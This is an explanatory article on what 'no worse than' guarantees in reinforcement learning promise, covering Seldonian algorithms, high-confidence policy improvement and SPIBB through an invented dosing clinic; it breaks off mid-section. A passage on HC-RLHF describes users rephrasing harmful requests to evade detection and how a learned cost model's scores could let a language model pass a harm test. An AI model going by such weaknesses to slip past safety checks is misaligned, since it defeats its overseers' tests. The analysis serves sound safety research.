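# "No worse than the baseline" and "no less safe than the mentor": what guarantees in reinforcement learning promise and what they permit

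## What a "no worse than" guarantee compares

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Engineers use it, or would like to, for choosing advertisements, steering robots and setting drug doses. In most such uses a clinician, a hand-written rule or older software already does the job, and the people responsible want to know that the learned replacement will not make matters worse. Several methods have theorems that guarantee some form of "no worse than", but the phrase can mean quite different things because the theorems use different standards of comparison. Four of the methods learn from records of past decisions. For Seldonian algorithms for reinforcement learning and safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the standard is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that produced the records. For high-confidence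 policy improvement, it is a minimum level of performance that the user sets. For bounds that rest on "single-policy concentrability", it is any policy that the records cover well enough, which may include the best possible one. Pessimistic agents instead learn on the job, and the standard is a human mentor who can take over.

### States, actions and rewards

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary. A *state* describes the program's current situation, and an *action* is something the program can do there. After each action the environment moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each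 action in each state. A doctor who prescribes one drug to nine patients in ten and another to the rest is following a policy, even if no one has written it down.

To compare two policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the *expected return*: the average, over all the chance in the policy and the environment, of the total reward that the policy collects. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less, so that

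ρ(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and so on. Since ρ(π) is an average, a policy that earns 0.5 every time and one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise have the same score. Since it adds up rewards, it also takes in only those consequences to which a designer attached a number.

### Learning from a log, and learning beside a mentor

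In standard reinforcement learning, the program tries its latest policy in the environment, observes what happens and adjusts. Levine and colleagues point out that this is often too expensive, as in robotics, or too dangerous, as in medicine and driving. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and does not interact with the environment until somebody deploys the finished policy. The existing policy that produced the log is called the *behavior policy* or *baseline*.

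A log holds much evidence about what the baseline did often and little about anything else. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give a small example of how this can go wrong. The best action always gives a reward of exactly 1/2. The others give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and the log contains very few trials of them. If one of these is tried only once and happens to give 1, its average in the log is 1, and a program that picks the highest average will pick it. More data does not help if the extra records are all of the common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any log of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action is the one logged more than 90% of the time and this program still loses almost 0.3 on average, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

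When decisions are made in sequence, the error can also spread. The value a program assigns to an action depends on the values it assigns to later states, so one wildly wrong estimate for a rare action can propagate through learning, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) puts it. Guarantees for offline learning exist largely to keep such estimates from determining what the new policy does.

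The other arrangement keeps a *mentor* available while the program acts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent (the learning program) that may at any step *query* the mentor, which means letting the mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, have in mind mentors such as a surgeon who oversees surgical machines and steps in when a case becomes difficult, or a backup driver in an autonomous car. Their agent must do nearly as well as the mentor and also become self-sufficient, meaning that the rate of queries falls towards zero. In this arrangement the agent has no period of study before deployment, so everything it does while learning happens in the real world.

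### A clinic with three doses

In an invented clinic, each patient receives one dose on a single visit, so there is one decision per patient and nothing carries over to the next. Rashidinejad and colleagues treat this problem, called a multi-armed bandit, as the simplest case of a Markov decision process, with a single state and γ = 0. The expected return of a policy is then its average reward per patient.

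The clinic stocks three doses. Dose U, the usual one, yields a reward of 0.70. Dose A usually yields 0.80, but it gravely harms 1 in 1,000 patients, which counts as a reward of 0, so its mean reward is 0.999 × 0.80 = 0.7992. Nobody has ever given dose N.

The clinician gives U to 90% of patients and A to 10%. This policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.7992 = 0.7099 and causes, on average, one grave harm per 10,000 patients. The log covers 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 received U, 1,000 received A and none received N. It may well contain no cases of grave harm.

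| Dose | Reward | Mean reward | Clinician's share | Patients in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.70 always | 0.70 | 90% | 9,000 |
| A | 0.80, but 0 once in 1,000 | 0.7992 | 10% | 1,000 |
| N | unknown | unknown | 0% | 0 |

The clinician's 90/10 mixture is the baseline for a program that learns from the log. If the program instead treats patients as it learns and can pass a case back to the clinician, the clinician is the mentor.

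The log would look the same whether N cured every patient or killed every patient. Plaut and colleagues call the general problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and without some further assumption an agent can only tell which is which by trying. Always trying unknown actions eventually leads to disaster, but never trying them may mean missing the high reward.

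The clinic is simpler than real dosing, but it resembles problems researchers have studied. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) used a metabolic simulator to adjust the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals, treating dangerously low blood sugar as the harm to avoid.

### Five blanks

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the guarantee known as *safe policy improvement* in one line:

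Pr( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here π_b is the baseline and π_new is the policy that the algorithm returns. The formula means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return of the new policy is no more than ζ below that of the baseline. It specifies a quantity to compare, a baseline, a probability of failure and a permitted shortfall, but not the assumptions under which it holds. Every guarantee discussed here has all five parts, though not always as numbers.

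**The quantity compared** in the formula above is the expected return, but it can be something else. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues let the user define a measure of harm and compare policies on that. Cohen and Hutter measure a policy's value from the present moment on, given everything that has happened so far, rather than the total since the start. Their second theorem concerns whether the agent causes an event that has never happened before, and doesn't compare totals.

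The baseline can be a policy, a number or a person. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, assume access to the baseline policy itself, which they consider natural because the aim is to improve an existing policy. In Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user sets a minimum performance, which can be the old policy's return or any other number. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove bounds against any single policy that the data cover, whether or not anyone has ever used that policy in full. In the work on mentors, the baseline is what the mentor would have achieved.

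For Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, **the probability of failure**, δ, is a property of the procedure that produces a policy. They warn against reading it as a property of the policy itself, because calling a policy safe states a belief about it in light of the data. If one collected the log many times and ran the algorithm on each, it would return a policy below the floor in at most a fraction δ of the runs. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian criterion, which keeps the log fixed and takes the probability over the environments that are plausible given that log. Both readings are defensible, but δ = 0.05 means something different under each.

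**The permitted shortfall**, ζ, can make the word "improvement" misleading. Galesloot and colleagues note that ζ is slack, so the new policy need not improve on anything, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls it an admissible performance loss. In the clinic, a ζ of 0.01 would allow a policy of giving U to everybody, which scores 0.70, 0.0099 less than the clinician. Some methods let the user choose the shortfall, while in others the analysis determines it.

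These guarantees depend on their assumptions more than the usual brief mention suggests. The most common assumption is that the future will resemble the past. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh state it explicitly and add that their guarantees become approximate when it fails. They note that companies that select advertisements often retrain every day for this reason. For an agent with a mentor, the usual assumption is instead that the true environment is among the candidates the agent considers.

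The table fills in the blanks for each guarantee. In it, β is Cohen and Hutter's parameter for how much of the agent's belief its worst-case reasoning must cover.

| Guarantee | Quantity | Baseline | Probability of failure | Permitted shortfall | Chief assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas and colleagues, 2015) | Expected return | A floor that the user sets | At most δ | None below the floor | Stable environment; known behavior policies |
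| Seldonian reinforcement learning (Thomas and colleagues, 2017) | A harm that the user defines | The initial policy | At most δ | None | The user can recognise the harm in a record |
| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | Expected return | The policy that produced the log | At most δ | ζ, which the analysis yields | Finite, stable environment; known baseline |
| Single-policy concentrability (Rashidinejad and colleagues) | Expected return | Any policy that the data cover | Averaged over possible logs | Shrinks as the log grows | The log contains enough of what that policy does |
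| Pessimistic agent, performance (Cohen and Hutter) | Value from the present history on | The mentor | Zero | None in the limit; no bound at a finite time | True environment and true mentor among the agent's candidates |
| Pessimistic agent, precedent (Cohen and Hutter) | Whether the agent causes an event without precedent | The history so far | Falls to zero as β approaches 1 | None | As above, and candidate models rich enough to detect the event |
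| Learning by asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Total reward from the same start | The mentor | Result holds on average | Grows more slowly than the number of steps | Lessons carry over between similar states |

### The bad update and the irreversible event

Behind the different entries stand two worries. They are not opposites, and some researchers have both, but they lead to different demands.

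Laroche and colleagues worry that a bad policy update could stay in force for a long time, because software on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly and because the outcome of a choice in crop management or clinical tests may take years to appear. On this view, the current policy is the sensible point of comparison, since people know it, have lived with its results, and somebody has judged those results acceptable. The change is what needs proof. The comparison is also practical, because it needs only the log and can be made before any patient is treated under the new policy. But it accepts the judgment that the old policy is acceptable without examining it. Galesloot and colleagues make this criticism of SPIBB, which treats a policy as safe if it is about as good as a baseline assumed to be safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues propose that users choose their own measure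 of harm, which helps with harms they can name but, as the paper says plainly, not with behaviour they never considered.

This remainder troubles Cohen and Hutter. They argue that designers could simply forbid every bad outcome if they could list them all, but that nobody can write such a list for a sufficiently complex environment. Plaut and colleagues add that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that later success can make up for any error, whereas no amount of good driving makes up for a fatal crash. They call such irreparable errors catastrophes. These errors can also be less dramatic than a crash. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which deals with software agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, lists deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and committed payments, and points out that one such step early in a job can limit every later correction.

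A log offers little reassurance to people worried about catastrophe, because it doesn't record disasters that haven't happened yet. A low average risk isn't enough either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between driving the *average* chance of catastrophe per step to zero and driving the *total* chance over the whole run to zero. An agent can achieve the first and still be likely to encounter a catastrophe at some point, because small chances add up over many steps.

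Cohen and Hutter's remedy requires somebody competent to answer queries and a rule for when the agent should ask. They concede that their agent is idealised and can be computed only when its set of candidate models is very simple. They also see a risk in relying on a mentor to step in and prevent disaster, because a person who can be trusted never to blunder into a complicated failure may still not recognise the sequence of actions that leads to it.

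Much of the disagreement depends on whether past data cover the danger. If the process is stable, the log is large and every serious harm shows up in the reward, worrying about irreversible events seems to add little. But if the program can do things nobody has done before, the old policy's return is little evidence about them. In the clinic, someone who fears a bad update would want to know whether a new mixture of U and A averages at least 0.7099, while someone who fears an irreversible event would worry about the first day the program chooses N, however good the estimate for N looked.

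## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

One way to support a "no worse than" promise is to test the new policy before anyone uses it and keep the old one if the result is in doubt. Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has developed this approach with co-workers since 2015. In their method, high-confidence policy improvement, the user supplies a log, a performance floor ρ₋ and an allowed probability of failure δ. The algorithm searches for a better policy, picks one candidate and tests it on records it did not use in the search. It then returns either the candidate or *No Solution Found*, in which case the old policy stays in place.

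The candidate has never run, so its return has to be estimated from records that another policy produced. Researchers could already do this, but Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) pointed out in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimates came with no measure of how far to trust them. They proposed a lower confidence bound, a number that the candidate's true expected return exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The candidate passes if this bound is above the floor.

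### Reweighting the old records

The bound starts from *importance weighting*. A *trajectory* is one complete run, such as a patient's whole course of treatment. For each action in it, one divides the probability that the new policy would take that action by the probability that the old policy gave it, and then multiplies these ratios together:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

The importance-weighted return of the trajectory is X = wR, where R is its return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one therefore count for more. A single X can be far from the new policy's expected return, ρ(π_new), but the expected value of X under the old policy equals it exactly.

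This equality holds only if the old policy takes each action the new one might take at least some of the time. If it never takes some of those actions, Thomas and colleagues note, the method underestimates the new policy's return. In the clinic, a policy of always giving dose N has a weight of zero for every patient in the log, so its estimated return is zero and it fails the test.

### A bound that survives large weights

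The average of X over a finite log can be too high by chance, and importance weights make this error worse because they can make X much larger than any real return. Ordinary confidence bounds widen with the range of the data, so a few enormous values would make them too wide to be useful.

Thomas and colleagues deal with this by cutting off each value at a threshold c, so that Y = min{X, c}. Since the cut can only lower the average, any lower bound on the average of Y is also a lower bound on the return of the new policy. For n trajectories, the bound is

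L = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n),

where Ȳ is the mean of the cut-off values and s² their sample variance. The middle term is the price of a high threshold and the last term the price of widely scattered data. A low c throws away part of the average, while a high c costs more in the middle term.

Trying many thresholds on the same records and keeping the best would bias the bound upwards. The algorithm therefore chooses c on one twentieth of the records and computes L on the rest. The bound is valid whatever the shape of the distribution of X, provided X is never negative.

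### One candidate, one test

Each test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, but if an algorithm tests two policies on the same records, the chance that at least one bad policy passes can reach 2δ. Testing thousands of policies would be likely to turn up one that passed only by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one fifth of the trajectories to choose one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it once.

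Among the policies that it predicts will pass the test, the search picks the one with the highest estimated return. If it finds none, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. It ranks policies using weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights and varies less than ordinary importance sampling but is slightly biased. The bias does not weaken the guarantee, because the test does not use that estimate.

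With few records, the search tends to overfit and find policies that look excellent on the training records but then fail. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the new policy gets a share of one half, an action the old policy takes 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm sets the share by k-fold cross-validation, holding out each slice of the training records in turn to see which share predicts best.

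### Always giving dose A

In the clinic example, data from 2,000 of the 10,000 patients are used to search for a candidate policy, and data from the other 8,000 are used to test it. The floor is the clinician's own expected return, 0.7099, and δ is 0.05. The candidate with the highest estimated return gives A to everybody. The clinician gave A with probability 0.1, so a patient who received A has an importance weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and a patient who received U has a weight of 0. A patient who received A and did well contributes 10 × 0.80 = 8.

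The algorithm uses 400 of the test patients to choose c and arrives at 8, since a lower threshold would cut into the average and a higher one would gain nothing. Suppose that 760 of the remaining 7,600 patients received A and that one of them suffered the grave harm. Then

- the mean is Ȳ = 759 × 8 / 7,600 = 0.7989;
- the price of the threshold is 7 × 8 × ln 40 / (3 × 7,599) = 0.0091;
- the price of the scatter is √(2 × 5.754 × ln 40 / 7,600) = 0.0747.

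The bound is 0.7989 − 0.0091 − 0.0747 = 0.7151, which is above the floor, so the algorithm returns the policy. The table shows the same calculation for some other candidates, as if each had been tested.

| Candidate | Estimated return | Lower bound | Against the floor of 0.7099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everybody | 0.799 | 0.715 | Passes |
| A for half, U for half | 0.749 | 0.711 | Passes |
| The clinician's own 90/10 mixture | 0.710 | 0.708 | Fails |
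| N for everybody | 0 | Just below 0 | Fails |

The clinician's own policy fails because a lower bound always lies below the estimate. To pass, a candidate's estimate must exceed the floor by more than the statistical margin. "Always A" passes only narrowly. If the random split had put 754 A patients among the 7,600 instead of 760, the bound would have been 0.709 and the answer No Solution Found. The number of A patients can easily vary by a dozen between random splits, so two clinics with identical records could get opposite answers.

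### Tighter bounds that assume more

Thomas and colleagues offer two alternatives that need less data. Student's t-test treats the average of X as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. In the clinic, it gives a bound of about 0.756 for "always A" on all 8,000 test patients. The other, a bootstrap method called BCa, draws 2,000 new samples with replacement from the recorded values and uses the spread of their averages to place the bound.

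Neither the t-test nor BCa is certain to respect δ, and Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either one *semi-safe*, meaning that it would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true. They compared these two bounds with the truncated bound on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, aiming at an error rate of 5%. The truncated bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test was too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% on larger ones. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% throughout. Thomas (2015) ran a million trials for his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and found BCa's error rate slightly above the permitted rate.

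One argument for the looser methods is practical, since medical researchers rely on the same bootstrap. Another is that in a changing environment, assuming normality may be a minor error compared with assuming that the environment stays the same.

### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three problems, each time with δ = 0.05 and an estimate of the initial policy's return as the floor. The first was a 4 × 4 grid in which the program has to get from one corner to the opposite one and loses a point at every step. The second was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The third, which used data from a Fortune 20 company, was digital marketing, where the policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a website.

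On Mountain Car, the truncated bound never allowed a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It could certify an improvement with 900, or with 400 when combined with cross-validation. BCa needed the least data and gave improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. On the grid, conservative policy iteration, an older method proven to improve at every step, needed more trajectories than the plots covered to make a single change.

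They also ran the method repeatedly, deploying each policy that passed and using it to collect new data. The guarantee applied to each update separately. This version did better with the same amount of data because the newer data came from better policies. They then counted how often a policy that had passed was actually below the floor. This never happened on the grid or in marketing, and it happened in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, compared with the permitted 5%.

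The low rates are good evidence that the bounds are cautious, though the marketing figure comes from only ten trials per variant, too few to tell 0% from 5%. The gap between 0.6% and 5% is also a drawback, because an overcautious test rejects policies that are in fact better. Thomas's dissertation gives an example from marketing. The old policy drew clicks from 0.432% of visitors, and Thomas took the new policy's true rate to be 0.496%. With 100,000 trajectories, the exact method could certify only that the new rate was at least 0.447%, which is about a quarter of the gain.

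### Why long sequences are expensive

All of this becomes harder as the number of decisions grows, because the importance weight is a product with one factor per decision. If each patient in the clinic came four times, a patient who received A every time would have a weight of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000, and a log of 10,000 patients would contain, on average, only one such patient.

Less drastic policies run into the same problem more slowly. The number of trajectories that a bound needs grows roughly in proportion to the average *squared* weight. For a policy that gives A to half the patients, each visit contributes a factor of 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 = 2.78, which over ten visits becomes 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000. A policy that raises the share of A from 10% to only 15% has a factor of 1.028 per visit, or about 1.3 over ten visits. The data needed therefore grows exponentially with the horizon,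 at a rate that depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one. This is one reason mixtures that stay near the old policy are easier to certify.

In his dissertation, Thomas used importance weights to estimate the return of one grid policy from 500,000 trajectories of another. Of the estimates, 357,160 fell into a single bar of the histogram, and a long thin tail of larger ones made up much of the average. Weighting each reward only by the factors for the actions before it reduces this skew, because early rewards are no longer multiplied by later factors, but late rewards are still multiplied by the product of all the factors.

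### Harms that the user defines

A test on expected return can pass a policy that does more harm than the old one, however much data it uses. In the clinic, "always A" correctly passes because its expected return is higher than the clinician's, but it gravely harms 1 patient in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who objects to that increase needs a test that measures harm.

In 2019 the journal *Science* published such a framework, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user chooses one or more functions g, each a measure of some undesirable behaviour, arranged so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means that the solution θ is acceptable. For each function, the user also chooses a δ. The designer of the algorithm must then make sure that

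Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i,

where D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns. Within these limits, the algorithm tries to do as well as it can on its ordinary objective. The paper calls such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The older tests on expected return are a special case, in which the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in performance.

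As in the 2015 work, the probability applies to the algorithm, not to any one solution. The paper's supplement explains why it would not be enough to admit every solution that looks acceptable with 95% confidence. If there are many solutions, an algorithm that picks freely among those admitted could return a bad one far more than 5% of the time. The guarantee also covers each constraint separately, so a user who wants a 95% probability that two harms both stay within limits has to write them as a single constraint g.

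For reinforcement learning, the user can define the harm by marking what went wrong in past records. Let r′ be −1 for a record in which something bad happened and 0 for any other. Then

g(θ) = E[r′ | old policy] − E[r′ | θ]

is the increase in the rate of bad outcomes, and the constraint requires that there be no increase. The user has to recognise a bad outcome but needn't know which policies cause it. In the clinic, marking the grave harms gives "always A" a g of 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, which violates the constraint, although with a harm this rare a log of 10,000 patients cannot settle the matter.

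Scoring harm instead of reward also reverses the effect of untried actions. An action missing from the log adds nothing to the estimate, which counts against the policy when the scores are positive rewards but makes the action look harmless when harm is −1 and everything else is 0. The Seldonian algorithm for reinforcement learning therefore assumes that the old policy covers every action a candidate might take, and it rejects any candidate for which the log holds no matching record.

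The group's introduction for general readers, UMass' *AI Safety*, explains that the framework asks for high probability rather than certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act. The algorithm must also be allowed to answer No Solution Found, because a user may ask for something impossible or for more confidence than the data can support.

### Predicting grades

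The first demonstration in the *Science* paper is a prediction task, with no sequence of decisions. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exams. They tried three standard methods: linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. On average, all three overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points between the two errors.

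They then defined g as the size of this gap minus 0.05 and set δ to 0.05. The Seldonian versions of linear regression always returned a solution, with gaps between 0.01 and 0.03. Reducing the gap made their predictions slightly less accurate overall. An ordinary regression with a penalty for unequal errors left a gap of 0.26 when the penalty was small and 0.04 when it was ten times larger. A penalty can therefore work, but nobody knows in advance how large it has to be. These results come from leaving out one student at a time and training on all the others, so the 43,303 runs share nearly all their data. They show that the method works on this data set, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail on new ones.

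A second experiment tested the failure rate more directly. The team predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, using 250 random samples for each training set size. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably kept violations below 5% under all five definitions. Two other methods designed for fairness each failed under at least one definition. With small samples, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no solution, or a less accurate one.

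An exact guarantee can require much more data. In an artificial example about job applicants in the supplement, the version with a strict bound needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the version with a t-test needed about 10,000. The paper calls algorithms of the t-test type *quasi-Seldonian*, which corresponds to "semi-safe" in the earlier work.

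### Adjusting insulin doses

The insulin study, which an earlier version of the paper had already included, is closer to a real problem of control. Too little insulin before a meal lets blood sugar rise too far, and too much can cause confusion, coma or death. A small program called a bolus calculator suggests the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CF and CR are two settings that differ from person to person. The team simulated one adult in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. They assumed a doctor had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Every day the simulated patient ate three meals of random size at random times and used a pair of settings drawn at random from those ranges.

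The algorithm could replace this old policy with any of 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. Its objective penalised all departures from the target, weighing low blood sugar twice as heavily as high. The constraint, with δ = 0.05, was that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent. The algorithm tested all 27 candidates on the same data, so it used a much stricter confidence level for each. Treating the day's settings as a single random draw gave each day one weight, however many meals it contained, instead of a product of weights over time.

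Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after a month of data and always did after five months. It never chose a policy that increased low blood sugar. The same algorithm without the constraint often chose such policies when it had little data, even though its objective already penalised low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data before it was safe 95% of the time. The Seldonian version began to return solutions frequently at around the same point, so on this problem the guarantee caused little delay.

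The new settings increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. In a further 32 trials, the team treated high blood sugar as the undesirable behaviour instead. Each of the 27 candidates would then have either broken the constraint or lowered the expected return, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found every time. Replacing the graded measure of low blood sugar with a plain count of time below a threshold also worked, but it took more data, probably because most days then contribute only zeros.

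The evidence comes from a simulator, and the paper states that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use. According to the supplement, the estimates used an approximate model of the patient to reduce their variance, and without it harmful changes were more frequent, though still well below 5%.

### What has to be true

Each of these tests assumes *stationarity*, which means that the mix of starting situations, the way the environment responds to actions and the way rewards arise all stay the same as when the log was recorded. If the clinic starts to admit frailer patients, the bound of 0.715 no longer applies to the people it treats. The 5% in δ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. A larger log doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around an outdated estimate.

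Deployment can itself cause the change. Thomas and colleagues cite research on services that retrain on their own users' data. People the service treats badly may leave, so the next round of training includes fewer of them and the bias may grow. Their group has since worked on relaxing the assumption. The *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* page lists versions for environments that change over time, for models trained in one city and used in another with a different population, and for training data that an adversary has corrupted. It also lists a version that uses a model of the environment to avoid the high variance of importance weights.

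Importance weighting also requires the probability with which the old policy took each recorded action, and small errors in that probability matter. If the clinic believed that it gave A to 8% of patients when the true figure was 10%, it would give each A patient a weight of 12.5 and estimate the return of "always A" at about 1.0, although the dose never yields more than 0.80. A clinician who gave A mainly to sturdier patients, for reasons she didn't write down, would cause a similar error, and no calculation from the log could reveal it.

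The old policy must also vary in the actions it takes. According to the insulin study's supplement, if a patient had used only one pair of settings, the algorithm could not have evaluated any other. Someone therefore has to accept some deliberate variation in treatment before the test can begin.

Finally, the user's floor can be wrong. In the 2015 experiments it was an estimate, but the test treated it as exact. The insulin algorithm accounts for this uncertainty by comparing a lower bound for the new policy with an upper bound for the old one. Neither method checks whether the floor is high enough to be called "safe".

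### Testing a language model before release

The same design has been applied to training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons, and the language model is then trained to score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier, Thomas and colleagues (2025) train two such models, one that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. Their method, HC-RLHF, makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold τ. It then tests the result on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is too high, the method returns No Solution Found, and the developer may go back to the base model.

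This test needs no importance weights because a candidate language model can answer a few thousand stored prompts without anyone acting on the answers, whereas a candidate dosing policy can't be tried on patients without risk. Without the weights, the test also avoids the exponential need for data, at least for single responses. To make a pass more likely, the training step uses a stricter limit than the test, and Chittepu and colleagues deliberately inflate the margin between the two.

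HC-RLHF was tested by fine-tuning three small models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials on the smallest model, with the safety threshold τ set to 0 and the allowed failure probability δ set to 0.1, there were no failures. This is limited evidence, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still get through 30 independent trials without a failure about 4% of the time, and these trials resampled their data from a single set. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, with a single run for each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, it judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, and the rest were ties.

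The proof uses a t-test and assumes that the cost estimates follow a normal distribution. The 2019 supplement warned against calling an algorithm fully Seldonian when it relies on such an assumption, so by its terms HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. Chittepu and colleagues show that a distribution-free bound could replace the t-test if the costs are bounded. They also assume stationarity, meaning that prompts in use resemble those in training, but they acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, as some users of a public chatbot will try to do.

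Another weakness is g itself. In the insulin study, the simulator reported blood sugar directly, whereas here a learned model determines what counts as harm, and the same model supplied the failure count in the 30 trials. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that cost models trained on comparisons can give unsafe scores to responses that people have labelled safe, and that such models often react to keywords more than to intent. The formula for training HC-RLHF's cost model suggests one way this can happen. It depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses, so adding the same number to every score wouldn't affect how well the model fits the comparisons. But it would shift the average cost, which can change whether that average is below zero. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.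 Chittepu and colleagues leave these out, so the comparisons alone don't determine how harmful a model's responses can be, on average, while still passing at τ = 0.

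## Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, even if the policy improves on the baseline in ninety situations and is risky in ten others. When data are scarce, it usually returns No Solution Found. Laroche and colleagues proposed deciding separately for each situation. Their method, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), lets the new policy depart from the baseline only in choices that the log covers well and copies the baseline everywhere else. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling as in BCa.

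### From beliefs about the environment to a set of environments

The method starts from the *percentile criterion*, which Delage and Mannor introduced in 2010. A log does not pin down the environment, but it makes some environments more probable than others, and a Bayesian can write this down as a probability distribution over environments. The criterion picks the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over that distribution, among the policies that satisfy

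Pr( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | log ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here M is an environment drawn from the distribution, and ρ(π, M) is the expected return of π in it. The new policy's expected return may be more than ζ below the baseline's only in environments whose total probability is at most δ. The guarantee compares the two policies in the same M, so an environment in which every treatment works badly does not count against the new policy.

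The criterion is too hard to compute directly. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow replaced the distribution in 2016 with a set of plausible environments. For each pair of a state s and an action a, the log gives an estimate of the probabilities of the next state. The set contains every environment whose probabilities differ from these estimates by at most

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ),

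where N(s, a) is the number of times the pair occurs in the log, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The difference is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two sets of probabilities, which can never exceed 2. The average rewards must be close to the recorded ones in the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ the true environment lies in this set, so a policy that stays within ζ of the baseline in every member of the set also does so in reality.

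Finding the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline, an aim that later work calls relative pessimism, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. A simpler route is to take the best policy in the estimated model. This policy is safe, in the sense of the formula above, if the log contains every state-action pair at least

N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

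times, where V_max is an upper limit on the size of any return. The difficulty lies in the word "every". Nobody in the clinic has ever received dose N, so the condition fails however many patients received U or A. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, too, the error for the worst-covered pair would have been 2, which rules out nothing.

### Counting, then copying

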